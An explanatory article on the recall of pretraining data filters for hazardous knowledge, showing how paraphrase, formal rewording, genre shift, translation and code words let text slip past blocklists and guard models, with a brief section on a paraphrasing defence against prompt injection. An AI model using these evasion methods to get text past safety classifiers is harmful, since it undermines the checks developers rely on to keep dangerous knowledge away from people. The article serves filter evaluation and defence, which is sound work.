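# Paraphrased, obfuscated and adversarially written hazardous text: how well document filters catch it

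## What does a document filter do, and what does its recall figure measure?

Pretraining data filtering removes selected documents from the text used to pretrain a language model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across hundreds of billions or trillions of words. Most of that text comes from web crawls, which automatically download web pages in bulk. A small part of it teaches knowledge useful for causing mass harm, for instance with biological weapons. Before training, a document filter scores every document and removes the ones it classes as hazardous.

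Developers and researchers often summarize a document filter's performance by its recall, the share of hazardous documents that it removes. They measure recall on ordinary documents or on test documents meant to resemble them. A filter with high measured recall may therefore still miss hazardous text that is paraphrased, written in code, disguised with altered characters, or written to evade the filter.

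### Why developers filter

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove with later training. A developer can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can train the refusals away. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, the developer cannot monitor how people use it or take back the copies.

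This is why removing the text before training is appealing. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, starts its blog post *Deep Ignorance* from the intuition that a model without knowledge of a dangerous subject is little help to an attacker, even if it never refuses a request. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that a developer can train the missing knowledge back in fairly efficiently, but doing so would be expensive for an attacker.

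Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies filter. EleutherAI observed in 2025 that the developers who report filtering for safety do not disclose their methods or how much data they remove, and Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about model cards, the documents that accompany a release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is typical. It lists removing near-duplicates, not-safe-for-work material and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future filtering.

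Recall matters because people want to use it to support a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system poses an acceptable level of risk. One kind of safety case rests on inability, meaning that the model could not do the harm even if somebody tried to make it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to make this argument. A red team (experts who play the attacker) lists the ways the system could cause a catastrophe and designs proxy tasks to stand in for them. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks both before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations of the tasks. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it, and that the model will not acquire it after release.

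That next-to-last step is shaky because, as Clymer and colleagues note, models sometimes do far better with careful prompting, fine-tuning can fail for mundane technical reasons, and an advanced model might hide what it can do. A filter offers a different kind of support. If a weapon takes specialised knowledge, that knowledge reaches the model only through certain documents, and the filter removed nearly all of them, then the model fails the tasks because it does not know enough, and better prompting will not help. The recall figure is the share of those documents that the filter removed.

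*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the EleutherAI post, itself connects its filtering experiments to inability arguments, and describes filtering as useful but not unbreakable. The University of Oxford, whose researchers took part in the study, went further in a press statement (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". Taken literally, that claim requires the filter to have a recall of 100%, or to miss too little hazardous text to teach the model anything.

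### Recall, precision and the threshold

A filter can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a hazardous document (a false negative), or remove a harmless one (a false positive). *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, spells out what each error does: a missed document stays available for the model to learn from, while a wrongly removed one takes useful text away. Two ratios keep count of them:

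Recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents

Precision = hazardous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

Precision and recall each mean little alone. For example, a filter that deletes the whole corpus has a recall of 100%. Precision is easier to check, because a researcher can estimate it by looking through a sample of what the filter removed. Recall is harder because its denominator is all hazardous documents, including those nobody has found.

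A filter removes documents that score above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also removes more harmless text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tried a range of thresholds to find the one that removed the most dangerous knowledge from a model with the least damage to its other abilities. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing scores 25%), with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities.

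Those questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It was designed as a safe proxy, so its questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous in itself. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that commercial models almost never refuse the chemistry questions, so the test is practical even for models with safeguards. But some questions in the biology part, WMDP-Bio, can be guessed from the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. Three language models could each pick the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question, so the researchers relied on the other 868.

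WMDP also includes documents, which matter more for filtering than its questions do. One collection holds 24,453 scientific papers that contain the proxy knowledge, including the source papers for the biology questions. Another holds 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues in effect treat a document as hazardous if it resembles those in the smaller collection. Their recall figure measures the share of such documents that the filter catches, and they leave open where a developer concerned about real weapons knowledge should draw the line.

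### One filter, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues published their filter in enough detail to follow a document through it. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from about 410 million documents in DCLM, an English web corpus. The last 50 billion, used in a phase called annealing, included more scientific text.

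The filter first checks every document against a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence gets a document removed or sent for further checking. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous WMDP papers. They then asked the same model whether each term on its own indicated biological risk. They kept a term only if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. Many of them look harmless, such as "bioinformatics", "firefly luciferase" and "microcephaly", which all appear in a random sample. A document with fewer than two listed terms stays in the corpus without further checks. About 91.6% of the web documents in the main phase were kept this way.

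A document with two or more terms goes on to a classifier, ModernBERT-Large. This is a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents to return a score instead of text. It can take in 8,192 tokens at a time, so it processes longer documents in chunks, and if any chunk scores above the threshold, the filter removes the whole document. One hazardous page is therefore enough to remove a long, otherwise harmless document, but a long document also has more chances of being removed by mistake.

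The conference version, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, illustrates the process with three sentences. One about the philosopher Albert Camus contains no listed term and stays. Advice to cover your cough mentions pathogens, goes to the classifier, gets a low score and stays too. A sentence that begins to announce the steps for making a pathogen gets a high score, and the filter removes it. (The diagram simplifies a little: a single term is enough to send a sentence on, where the real filter requires two.)

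The classifier's scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, and O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105. The filter therefore removes a document if the classifier gives any chunk roughly a 1% chance or more of being hazardous. They describe this choice by the share of annealing documents it removes, about 5%, and give no target for recall. They also trained a model on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of those in the main phase. The same classifier can be a strict or a lax filter depending on the threshold, so a recall figure is hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported too.

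A developer can also skip the classifier, as the researchers' "strong filter" does. It deletes every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the main-phase data and 9.36% of the annealing data. Their "weak filter" does the same in the main phase but runs both stages on the annealing data. Running both stages throughout took the most computation, but it added less than 1% to what training required.

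All of these versions remove a lot of harmless text. The weak filter, for example, deleted an encyclopaedia article on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short and a news story about oil prices. The researchers chose to err on the side of removing too much. The models did about as well as before on general tests, and EleutherAI concluded that removing too little is the more common worry.

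### What the 98% stands for

*Deep Ignorance* reports recall for the blocklist alone, before the classifier returns any documents to the corpus. The researchers tested the blocklist on two sets of documents.

| Test set | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP documents only | 9,782 | 12,884 | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| WMDP documents plus web pages | 10,809 | 19,521 | 98.21% | 44.02% |

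The hazardous documents in the WMDP-only set are 2,444 scientific papers and 7,338 language-model rewrites of such papers. So 98.02% is the blocklist's recall on scientific papers and rewrites of them, which is also the kind of text its terms came from.

The larger set adds 7,664 pages from the web corpus, all of which the blocklist had already escalated before Llama 3.3 70B labeled them. The set is therefore less realistic than it looks, because it excludes hazardous web pages with fewer than two listed terms. The blocklist's recall on the included web pages is 100% by construction.

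The published numbers support this. In the WMDP-only set, the blocklist caught 98.02% of 9,782 hazardous documents, or about 9,588. Counting all 1,027 hazardous web pages as caught gives (9,588 + 1,027) ÷ 10,809, or 98.21%, which matches the reported recall. Counting all 6,637 harmless web pages as false positives likewise accounts for the fall in precision from 58.28% to 44.02%. The slightly higher recall therefore doesn't measure how many hazardous web pages the blocklist missed. The web pages do show the blocklist's precision on web text, where only about 13% of the pages it flagged were hazardous by Llama's labels.

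O'Brien and colleagues write that the results suggest the filter catches the vast majority of hazardous documents. That seems fair for papers, but it is a guess for the web at large. They acknowledge elsewhere that they never measured the filter on the actual training corpus, because labelling enough of it would be too hard. They are right about the difficulty. The blocklist let through about 375 million web documents. If one in 100,000 of those were hazardous, it would have let through 3,750 hazardous documents, and someone would have to read about 100,000 documents to expect to find one.

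Instead, the researchers infer from the models' poor results on WMDP-Bio that recall was high enough. Those results are sensible evidence about the models, but nobody can then cite the inferred recall as a separate reason to believe the same results.

Citations tend to omit such qualifications. For example, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites the work as a hazardous biology classifier with 44% precision at 98% recall, but doesn't mention that these figures are for the keyword stage or how the web pages were labeled.

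Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones, and scored their classifiers on those. A large model with written instructions on what to flag scored best. But when they added it as a second check on the real corpus, a language model trained on the filtered text showed slightly more knowledge of the dangerous subjects than one trained without any filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

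### Averages, minima and two stages

Every recall figure is an average over some mixture of documents. Divide the hazardous documents into styles, such as papers, news stories and forum posts. If style *s* makes up a share *w*(*s*) of them, and the filter catches a fraction *R*(*s*) of that style, then

average-case recall = sum over all styles of *w*(*s*) × *R*(*s*).

A filter's recall figure depends on how common each style of hazardous text is in the tester's sample. A style that is rare in the sample hardly affects the figure, however badly the filter handles it.

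Worst-case recall drops the shares altogether. It is the lowest recall that a writer can force by rewriting hazardous text within stated limits while keeping its content:

worst-case recall = minimum over permitted rewrites *a* of *R*(*a*),

where *R*(*a*) is the recall after the writer has applied rewrite *a*. If the writer may choose a different rewrite for each document, a document counts as caught only when the filter catches every permitted version of it. The limits have to be part of the definition. A writer who may do anything at all, including deleting the content, can bring any filter's recall to zero, and the number would be worthless. As long as leaving the text alone is one of the permitted options, worst-case recall can never be higher than average-case recall on the same documents.

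With two stages in a row, the recalls multiply:

two-stage recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 on what stage 1 sends it.

The second factor is at most 1, so a two-stage filter catches at most what its first stage catches. If a blocklist catches 98% of hazardous documents and a classifier catches 95% of those it receives, together they catch 93.1%. A better classifier or a lower threshold can raise that figure to at most 98%. The classifier comes closer than the blocklist to assessing a document's meaning, but it receives only the documents that a word search has flagged.

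A filter's average recall can be high even if it detects one kind of document badly. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 hazardous documents, of which 9,700 are scientific papers and 300 are forum posts, and the filter detects the papers well but the forum posts badly.

| Style | Documents | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9,700 | 99% | 9,603 | 97 |
| Forum posts | 300 | 40% | 120 | 180 |
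| All | 10,000 | 97.2% | 9,723 | 277 |

The developer correctly reports 97.2% recall. But forum posts are 3% of the hazardous documents and 65% of the misses, so most of the hazardous documents left in the training data are forum posts. Raising recall on forum posts from 40% to a still-poor 80% would prevent 120 misses, more than the 97 prevented by catching every hazardous paper.

The developer may well not notice this. A random test sample of 1,000 hazardous documents would include about 30 forum posts, which is only enough to estimate recall on forum posts to within about 17 percentage points either way. A test set of only papers would give a recall of 99%.

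If we add 1,000 documents in the forum style and the filter catches 400 of them, the misses rise from 277 to 877. The number of documents that get through more than triples, although the number of hazardous documents grows by only a tenth. Recall measured on the larger set would be 92.0%, but the filter has not changed and the published figure is still 97.2%.

The extra thousand could come from accidental or deliberate evasion. Evasion is accidental when the wording is unusual for reasons unconnected with the filter. For example, the crawl may have added a forum whose users write in slang and shorthand and have never heard of training filters. A fresh random sample of hazardous documents would include such text, so average-case recall can account for it in principle. In deliberate evasion, a writer chooses wording because it gets past the filter. The writer can keep moving text into whichever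 style the filter handles worst, so no sample of existing documents can measure this kind of evasion, and worst-case recall is the figure that applies.

A document's wording or form can help it evade a filter in four main ways. Paraphrase puts the same content in different words or a different genre. Coded vocabulary replaces telltale terms with euphemisms or agreed names. Obfuscation changes a text's characters or encoding so that software reads it differently from a person. In adversarial writing, someone writes or alters a document on purpose to make a classifier mislabel it. The first three can also happen by accident, through a translation, a community's slang or a bad scan.

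## How much recall is lost when hazardous text is paraphrased or appears in an unfamiliar genre?

A classifier learns whatever separates the hazardous documents in its training set from the harmless ones, including the subject and the vocabulary and style that happen to go with it. Suppose a researcher uses general medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous topic, and trains a classifier to separate medical papers from ordinary web pages. Words such as "randomised" and "contraindicated" then predict the label very well, and so does a list of references. A forum answer that tells someone with a sprained ankle to rest it, wrap it and put frozen peas on it may give the same advice as a paper on ankle sprains, but it has almost none of those features, so the classifier may well give it a low score.

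A classifier can miss hazardous text when the documents it has to judge differ from the ones it learned from, a problem researchers call distribution shift. Testing on more papers and web pages from the training collection won't reveal the problem, because the shortcuts the classifier learned work there too.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this reliance on words in an audit of real filters. The audit ran four pretraining filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public web crawl. Guard models are classifiers that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. One filter was just a list of sexual terms, and the guard models agreed with it more than with the other three filters. That list and all three guard models flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences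 mentioning cisgender people.

The same audit found 2,948 sentences that passed all four filters but that one guard model classed as toxic or demeaning. Some of these probably did not need to be filtered out. Two students judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91% of the ones the guard models flagged.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues set out to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data and compared six ways of scoring a document.

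| Method | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, judges the text |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, judges the text against written rules |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Compares how well two models predict the text, one of them fine-tuned on harmful documents |
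| Holdout loss, prompted | Makes a similar comparison, with harmful documents placed in one model's prompt |
| FastText | Combines learned values for words and pairs of adjacent words |
| Named-entity matching | Measures how densely names from a list of dangerous items occur |

The last two methods depend directly on wording, so a paraphrase changes what they measure. The two constitutional classifiers can in principle respond to meaning.

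The researchers tested these methods on synthetic documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to produce the harmless documents. A version of the model without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The researchers then scored every method except named-entity matching by its F1, which combines precision and recall:

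F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, but it doesn't give recall by itself. An F1 of 0.94 could mean perfect precision with a recall of 0.89, or perfect recall with a precision of 0.89.

The bigger limitation is that every document in the test set is an answer to an exam-style question, written by versions of one language model. A classifier can do very well on such answers and still miss the same facts in a patent or a badly punctuated forum thread.

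Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the small fine-tuned classifier. Matching named entities in parallel brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the matching text. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter slightly worse than no filtering at all, even though it had the highest F1.

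Besides the gap between synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, so that a model learns the definition better from labelled examples. A simpler factor may also contribute. If the second step reviewed only documents the first had flagged, it could return some to the corpus but never catch new ones, so recall at a fixed threshold could fall but not rise. None of this explains why filtering would raise the score above the unfiltered model's, and that increase may be noise.

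They chose to use only the fine-tuned classifier. Filtering with it lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25), or about a third, of the model's advantage over guessing. The other two thirds remained even though the filter had an F1 of 0.94.

The filter's recall was not necessarily a third, because the researchers chose a threshold that spared harmless abilities, and a model can answer some WMDP questions from general science or by spotting the most likely option. But the result gives little reason to think that recall on the real corpus was close to what the synthetic test implied. Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged text and found that they matched the intended content, which supports the filter's precision but doesn't show how much it missed.

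*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) also reports that language models used as moderators do well on synthetic benchmarks but much worse on real tweets. LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta, excelled on synthetic examples of hatred towards immigrants but labelled openly hostile real posts about immigrants as safe.

Paraphrasing has also been tried as a defence against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to an AI agent in a document the agent will read. The defence paraphrases each document first to try to break up the hidden instructions. It had cut successful attacks by 55% to 84% on synthetic professional documents. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested it on 122 tasks built on real company filings, regulations, abstracts and incident reports. Attacks succeeded in 25.4% of cases without the defence and 24.6% with it, a difference of one task (p = 0.500). The sample is too small to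 rule out a modest benefit, and although the documents were real, a language model wrote the hidden instructions. Still, a 55% cut would have reduced the successes from 31 to about 14, a drop large enough to show up in this sample.

### Papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles

O'Brien and colleagues' expert-labelled documents for the *Deep Ignorance* filter were nearly all scientific papers. They warned that a classifier trained on papers might do badly on lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, so they took three steps to broaden the data.

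The researchers' main step was to have Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rewrite every hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. These rewrites make up 45,801 of the 67,517 hazardous documents in the classifier's training set. The researchers also added about 75,000 web pages labelled by the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and harmless documents on subjects such as law, economics and physics.

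All versions of a paper went into the same set, either training or test, so the test measures whether a filter recognises new content in the three rewritten genres (lectures, exams and articles). It does not measure recall on a genre absent from training, because all three genres appear in both sets, written by the same model from the same instructions. A stricter test would train the filter on papers, lectures and exams and measure its recall on articles.

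The test set without web pages contains 9,782 hazardous documents, of which 7,338 are rewrites. The blocklist missed about 194 of the 9,782, so even if every miss was a rewrite, its recall on rewrites would be 97.4%. Turning a paper into a lecture, an exam or an article therefore lowers the blocklist's recall very little, presumably because the technical terms survive. A lecture on ankle sprains for medical students would still mention the anterior talofibular ligament, though a neighbour's casual advice would not.

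The web pages add some of the missing variety, but the blocklist selected them, so they cannot represent hazardous text written in plain language. The researchers chose the labelling prompt because it performed well on their validation documents, about three quarters of which were papers and rewrites. If Llama 3.3 70B misjudges an unfamiliar kind of web page, its wrong label is treated as correct in both training and testing. *DETER*, which uses medicine as a stand-in topic, acknowledges a similar weakness. One classifier both selects its training data and defines some of its test sets, so the training and test data may share blind spots.

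### How much recall falls when the wording changes

Researchers have mostly measured the effect of rewording on guard models, which judge short questions and answers, while document filters judge whole pages. The numbers are therefore a guide to how classifiers of this type behave, but they don't transfer directly to document filters.

Recall drops most when harmful requests are written in formal language. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests in 13 language settings, based on national and regional AI regulations. They then had a language model rephrase each request as a professional or bureaucratic inquiry with the same intent. The table gives results for six of the eleven existing classifiers they tested.

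| Classifier | Recall, plain | Recall, formal | Harmless flagged, plain | Harmless flagged, formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 27% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 22% | 2% |
| Nemotron-8B | 59% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| DuoGuard-1.5B | 35% | 21% | 19% | 10% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Only one of the eleven, Llama-Guard-3-1B, did not lose recall, and it flagged harmless requests about as often as harmful ones.

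Part of the loss may be a threshold problem. The last two columns show that the classifiers flagged fewer formal requests of either kind, perhaps because formal language lowers every score. A developer could recover some of the recall by using a lower threshold for formal text.

Style may not explain the whole drop. The rewrites added context as well as changing the wording, and Zhao and colleagues designed them to hide the violation. Most of the classifiers were also trained on somewhat different rules about what counts as harmful. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels 82% of the time on average, so some of the apparent misses may be labelling errors.

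In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model to paraphrase chatbot responses while keeping the meaning, then had six guard models rate the versions. Depending on the guard model, 36% to 75% of the responses it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. By contrast, paraphrasing turned a confident safe rating into an unsafe one less than 1% of the time.

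These percentages are closer to worst-case recall over a short list of permitted rewrites than to drops in average-case recall, because a single successful paraphrase is enough to count. Values such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that some guard models had rated only a handful of responses confidently unsafe. Not every paraphrase kept the meaning. For example, "Don't let anyone in" is paired with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorized people in. More worryingly, a demand to shut mentally disabled people out of society scored 0.26 on a scale where 1 is safe, while a version phrased as official advice for their own protection scored 0.87.

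### From short posts to web pages

A change of genre can reduce recall as much as a paraphrase. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tested HateBERT, a classifier built from Reddit posts, on English web pages. HateBERT caught only 29% of the toxic pages, even at a threshold of 0.05, but 78% after it was fine-tuned on labelled web pages. Not all of that difference comes from genre, because HateBERT was meant for hate speech and the test also covered sexual content, self-harm, illegal activity and misinformation.

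Other models fine-tuned on the same pages had similar recall, 78% to 81%, so the training data mattered more than the choice of model. The best of them caught 88% of toxic sexual content but 44% of hate and violence. These figures measure agreement with labels from GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model. On a separate set of 491 pages labelled by experts, the prompt used to produce GPT-4 Omni's labels caught 79% of the toxic pages.

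Filters can also disagree because they learned from different examples. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared two classifiers that developers had used to clean real training corpora. One of them, Profanity Check, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the other, a FastText model, flagged. Without correct labels, the comparison can't show which classifier was right, but a developer who chose one over the other would have removed a largely different set of sentences.

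Research on detecting AI-written text has tested transfer between genres more systematically. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) trained a Chinese-language detector on one genre at a time. The version trained on questions and answers averaged 79.9% accuracy on other genres and fell to 61.8% on legal text, while the version trained on news never fell below 86.1%. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that one detector's F1 fell from 96.9 to 67.2 (out of 100) when it was tested on a more varied benchmark than the one it was trained on, but detectors trained on the varied benchmark lost nothing on the narrower one. If narrow training also hurts transfer for hazardous text, a filter trained mainly on papers, which are a narrow genre, should do worse on other genres than one trained on more varied text.

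### Other languages

*Deep Ignorance* filtered an English corpus with a blocklist drawn from English-language sources. A Spanish text would trigger that blocklist only through shared terms, such as gene names and the Latin names of species. This did little harm in an English corpus, but if a developer reused the filter on multilingual data, the blocklist, which is the filter's first stage, could lose most of its effect. *MiST* (2026), a study of cybersecurity training data, notes the same weakness in software that removes copies of test questions by matching strings. Such software catches exact and lightly edited copies but misses heavy paraphrases and translations.

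A classifier built on a multilingual language model should do better, since such models represent similar meanings in similar ways across languages. But *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a multilingual guard model, warns that high scores in English don't establish how well a classifier performs in other languages, because English training doesn't test where it separates hazardous from harmless text in those languages. The report also describes classifiers that wrongly treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. This error would raise recall in Arabic or Hindi, but it would also flag a lot of harmless text.

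Developers have started to extend filters to more languages. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, which removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. This fixes how much text is removed but leaves recall unknown, because one language may contain far more toxic text than another. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity, translates the training data into only 13 of them and relies on transfer to the rest. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), recent guard models are reported to cover 17 and 119 languages, but much of their non-English data is machine-translated English. Translated examples may teach a classifier little about how people write on a subject in Polish or Hindi.

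It is unclear how much recall filters lose when hazardous text is in another language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found chatbots' own safeguards only slightly weaker outside English, with differences by type of harm. The most informative test of a filter would be to translate the same hazardous documents into several languages and measure recall on each version. This would be safe and inexpensive with a stand-in topic such as general medicine.

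### Does training on rewrites repair the loss?

Training the classifier on rewritten documents works well for the kinds of rewriting included in training. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned their six guard models to give every paraphrase of a response the same score. Using the average of the paraphrases' scores as the target pushed ratings towards "safe", which made the models consistent but less accurate. A more cautious target, usually set below the middle of the scores, avoided this and slightly raised accuracy for five of the six models.

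They then tested the models on four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate speech. Averaging their published results gives the share of confidently unsafe responses that received a safe rating in at least one rewrite.

| Guard models | Ordinary paraphrases, before training | After | New styles, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three larger models | 50% | 10% | 40% | 24% |
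| Three smaller models | 55% | 7% | 56% | 23% |

Training removed about 80% to 87% of the failures on ordinary paraphrases and 40% to 59% of those on new styles. So roughly half the benefit carried over, and nearly a quarter of the unsafe responses could still pass in some new style. The comparison is approximate, because training changed which responses each model rated confidently unsafe. For three of the six models, more responses rated confidently safe flipped to unsafe in the new styles after training. Pinneri and Louizos caution that machine-written training and test paraphrases may share quirks, and that human-written variants would be a harder test.

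*BabelSafe* supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues trained their own guard model, BabelGuard-7B, partly on formal rewrites, and it caught 97% of new ones. It caught 49% of harmful chatbot responses, a type of text they had left out of training. Some of that drop reflects harder material, since gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught only 44% of the same responses. But BabelGuard-7B's recall on formal rewrites was still a very poor predictor of its recall on a new type of text.

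In *Deep Ignorance*, generating synthetic data took about 0.4% as much computation as training the language model, so adding forum answers, stories, children's explanations and translations to a document filter's training data should add little to the total. The Chinese detection results suggest that broad genres such as news may be especially worth including. But developers can only add genres they think of, and the transfer results give no reason to expect full recall on the others.

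In a two-stage filter, training on rewrites improves only the classifier, and a retelling that avoids the blocklist's terms never reaches the classifier. A developer could add more terms from the rewrites to the blocklist, but adding everyday words would flag much of the web. The best argument for the blocklist is that text detailed enough to teach a technical procedure usually needs technical words, so a plain-language version may leave out what a reader would need.

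## Can euphemisms and code names hide a topic from a filter?

A code name can preserve the technical detail that a plain-language retelling tends to lose because everyday words are vague. If a writer and a reader agree that "popcorn" means marijuana, the word is as exact as the one it replaces, and a blocklist of drug names won't contain it.

*Reading Thieves' Cant* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a study of criminal forums, gives the example of "popcorn", an ordinary word with a secret second sense. A blocklist can't include such words without removing a lot of harmless text. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) judged that only 28 of 5,895 tweets containing "smack", a slang name for heroin, were about opioids. A classifier that takes the surrounding words into account can do much better. GPT-5 flagged 30 of the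 tweets, including 25 of the 28. The human labeller was unsure about the other five.

An invented name has no innocent meaning. Yuan and colleagues give the example of "chocolope", a kind of marijuana, which hardly appears outside criminal forums. A blocklist misses the name until somebody adds it, but the entry then causes few false positives. If the name wasn't in a classifier's training data, the classifier's score depends on the rest of the text.

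Specialist shorthand can be just as opaque, though nobody means to hide anything. Home bakers, for instance, write "BF" for bulk fermentation, the dough's first long rise. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, count jargon or dialect as coded language only when the writer disguises the meaning on purpose. A developer can find accidental shorthand by sampling and add it to the blocklist, but people who use a code to avoid a filter can change the code once the filter catches it.

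### A bread recipe in gardening words

Suppose a developer filters out baking as a harmless stand-in topic, and somebody writes a bread recipe with every baking term replaced by a gardening term:

> Mix 500 g of soil, 350 g of rain, 10 g of gravel and 7 g of seed. Dig for ten minutes. Cover the bed for an hour, until it doubles in size. Shape it, leave it for another 40 minutes, then put it in a greenhouse at 230°C for 35 minutes.

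A blocklist containing "flour", "yeast", "dough", "knead" and "oven" finds nothing here, so in a two-stage filter the text would never reach the classifier.

If the classifier did receive it, the details would point to bread even though the individual words suggest gardening. No greenhouse reaches 230°C, gardeners don't weigh seed and soil to the gram, and a flower bed doesn't double in size within an hour. The proportion of liquid to solid and the order of the steps (mix, work, rest, shape, rest, heat) are normal for bread. The writer can't change these details much without spoiling the recipe.

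A classifier that has learned to rely on baking words may ignore other clues. A developer could change that by training it on recipes written in many different codes, so that vocabulary is no longer a reliable guide.

A code also has to cover most of the topic's vocabulary. Renaming only the bread would leave "flour" and "yeast" in the text, and two listed terms are enough to send a document to the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*. As the writer replaces more words, the text becomes odder and harder for anyone without the key to follow.

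### How euphemism detectors work

One way to find coded words is to hide a word, have a language model predict what fits in the gap, and compare its predictions with the word the writer used. For "put it in the ___ at 230°C", a model would probably predict "oven". One mismatch could be a joke or a mistake, but if the predictions for several gaps all relate to baking and the writer's words don't, the text is probably in code.

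Yuan and colleagues built an early detector, Cantreader, that looks for words that are used differently in different collections of text. They gathered 375,993 discussion threads from four criminal forums and about 1.2 million from Reddit. Cantreader represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it. Vectors from separately trained networks aren't comparable, so they trained a single network on both collections and gave each word two vectors, one for each collection.

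Cantreader compares the vectors that represent a word's use in two sources, where a similarity of 1 would mean identical use. For "popcorn", the similarity between Reddit and Silk Road, a drug market, was 0.256. A low score can also occur because Reddit users give a word an unusual sense. "Damage", for example, comes up there mostly in talk about computer games. Cantreader therefore also compares Reddit with Wikipedia, which gave a similarity of 0.474 for "popcorn". It reports a word if the first similarity is low and the second is high.

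Cantreader flagged 3,462 terms as jargon. These included 598 of 774 known jargon terms, a recall of 77.2%. The researchers checked 200 of the other flagged terms and confirmed that 182 were jargon, a precision of 91%.

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, used the hidden-word method in a different way. They started from known words for a forbidden subject and looked for other words that fit in the same places. With baking as the subject, the steps would be:

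1. Collect every forum sentence that contains a known baking word, such as "flour", and hide that word.
2. Fine-tune BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words, on the forum's posts, so that it learns how people there write.
3. Keep a sentence only if one of BERT's top five guesses is a known baking word. "Sift the ___ into a bowl" would probably stay, while "I ran out of ___" would probably go.
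4. Score every word in BERT's vocabulary by how well it fits the remaining gaps, and rank the words by score.

The score of a candidate word *c* is

score(*c*) = sum over all kept sentences *m* of P(*c* | *m*),

where P(*c* | *m*) is the probability that BERT gives to *c* in the gap in sentence *m*. If forum members often write "sift the soil", "soil" should rise up the ranking.

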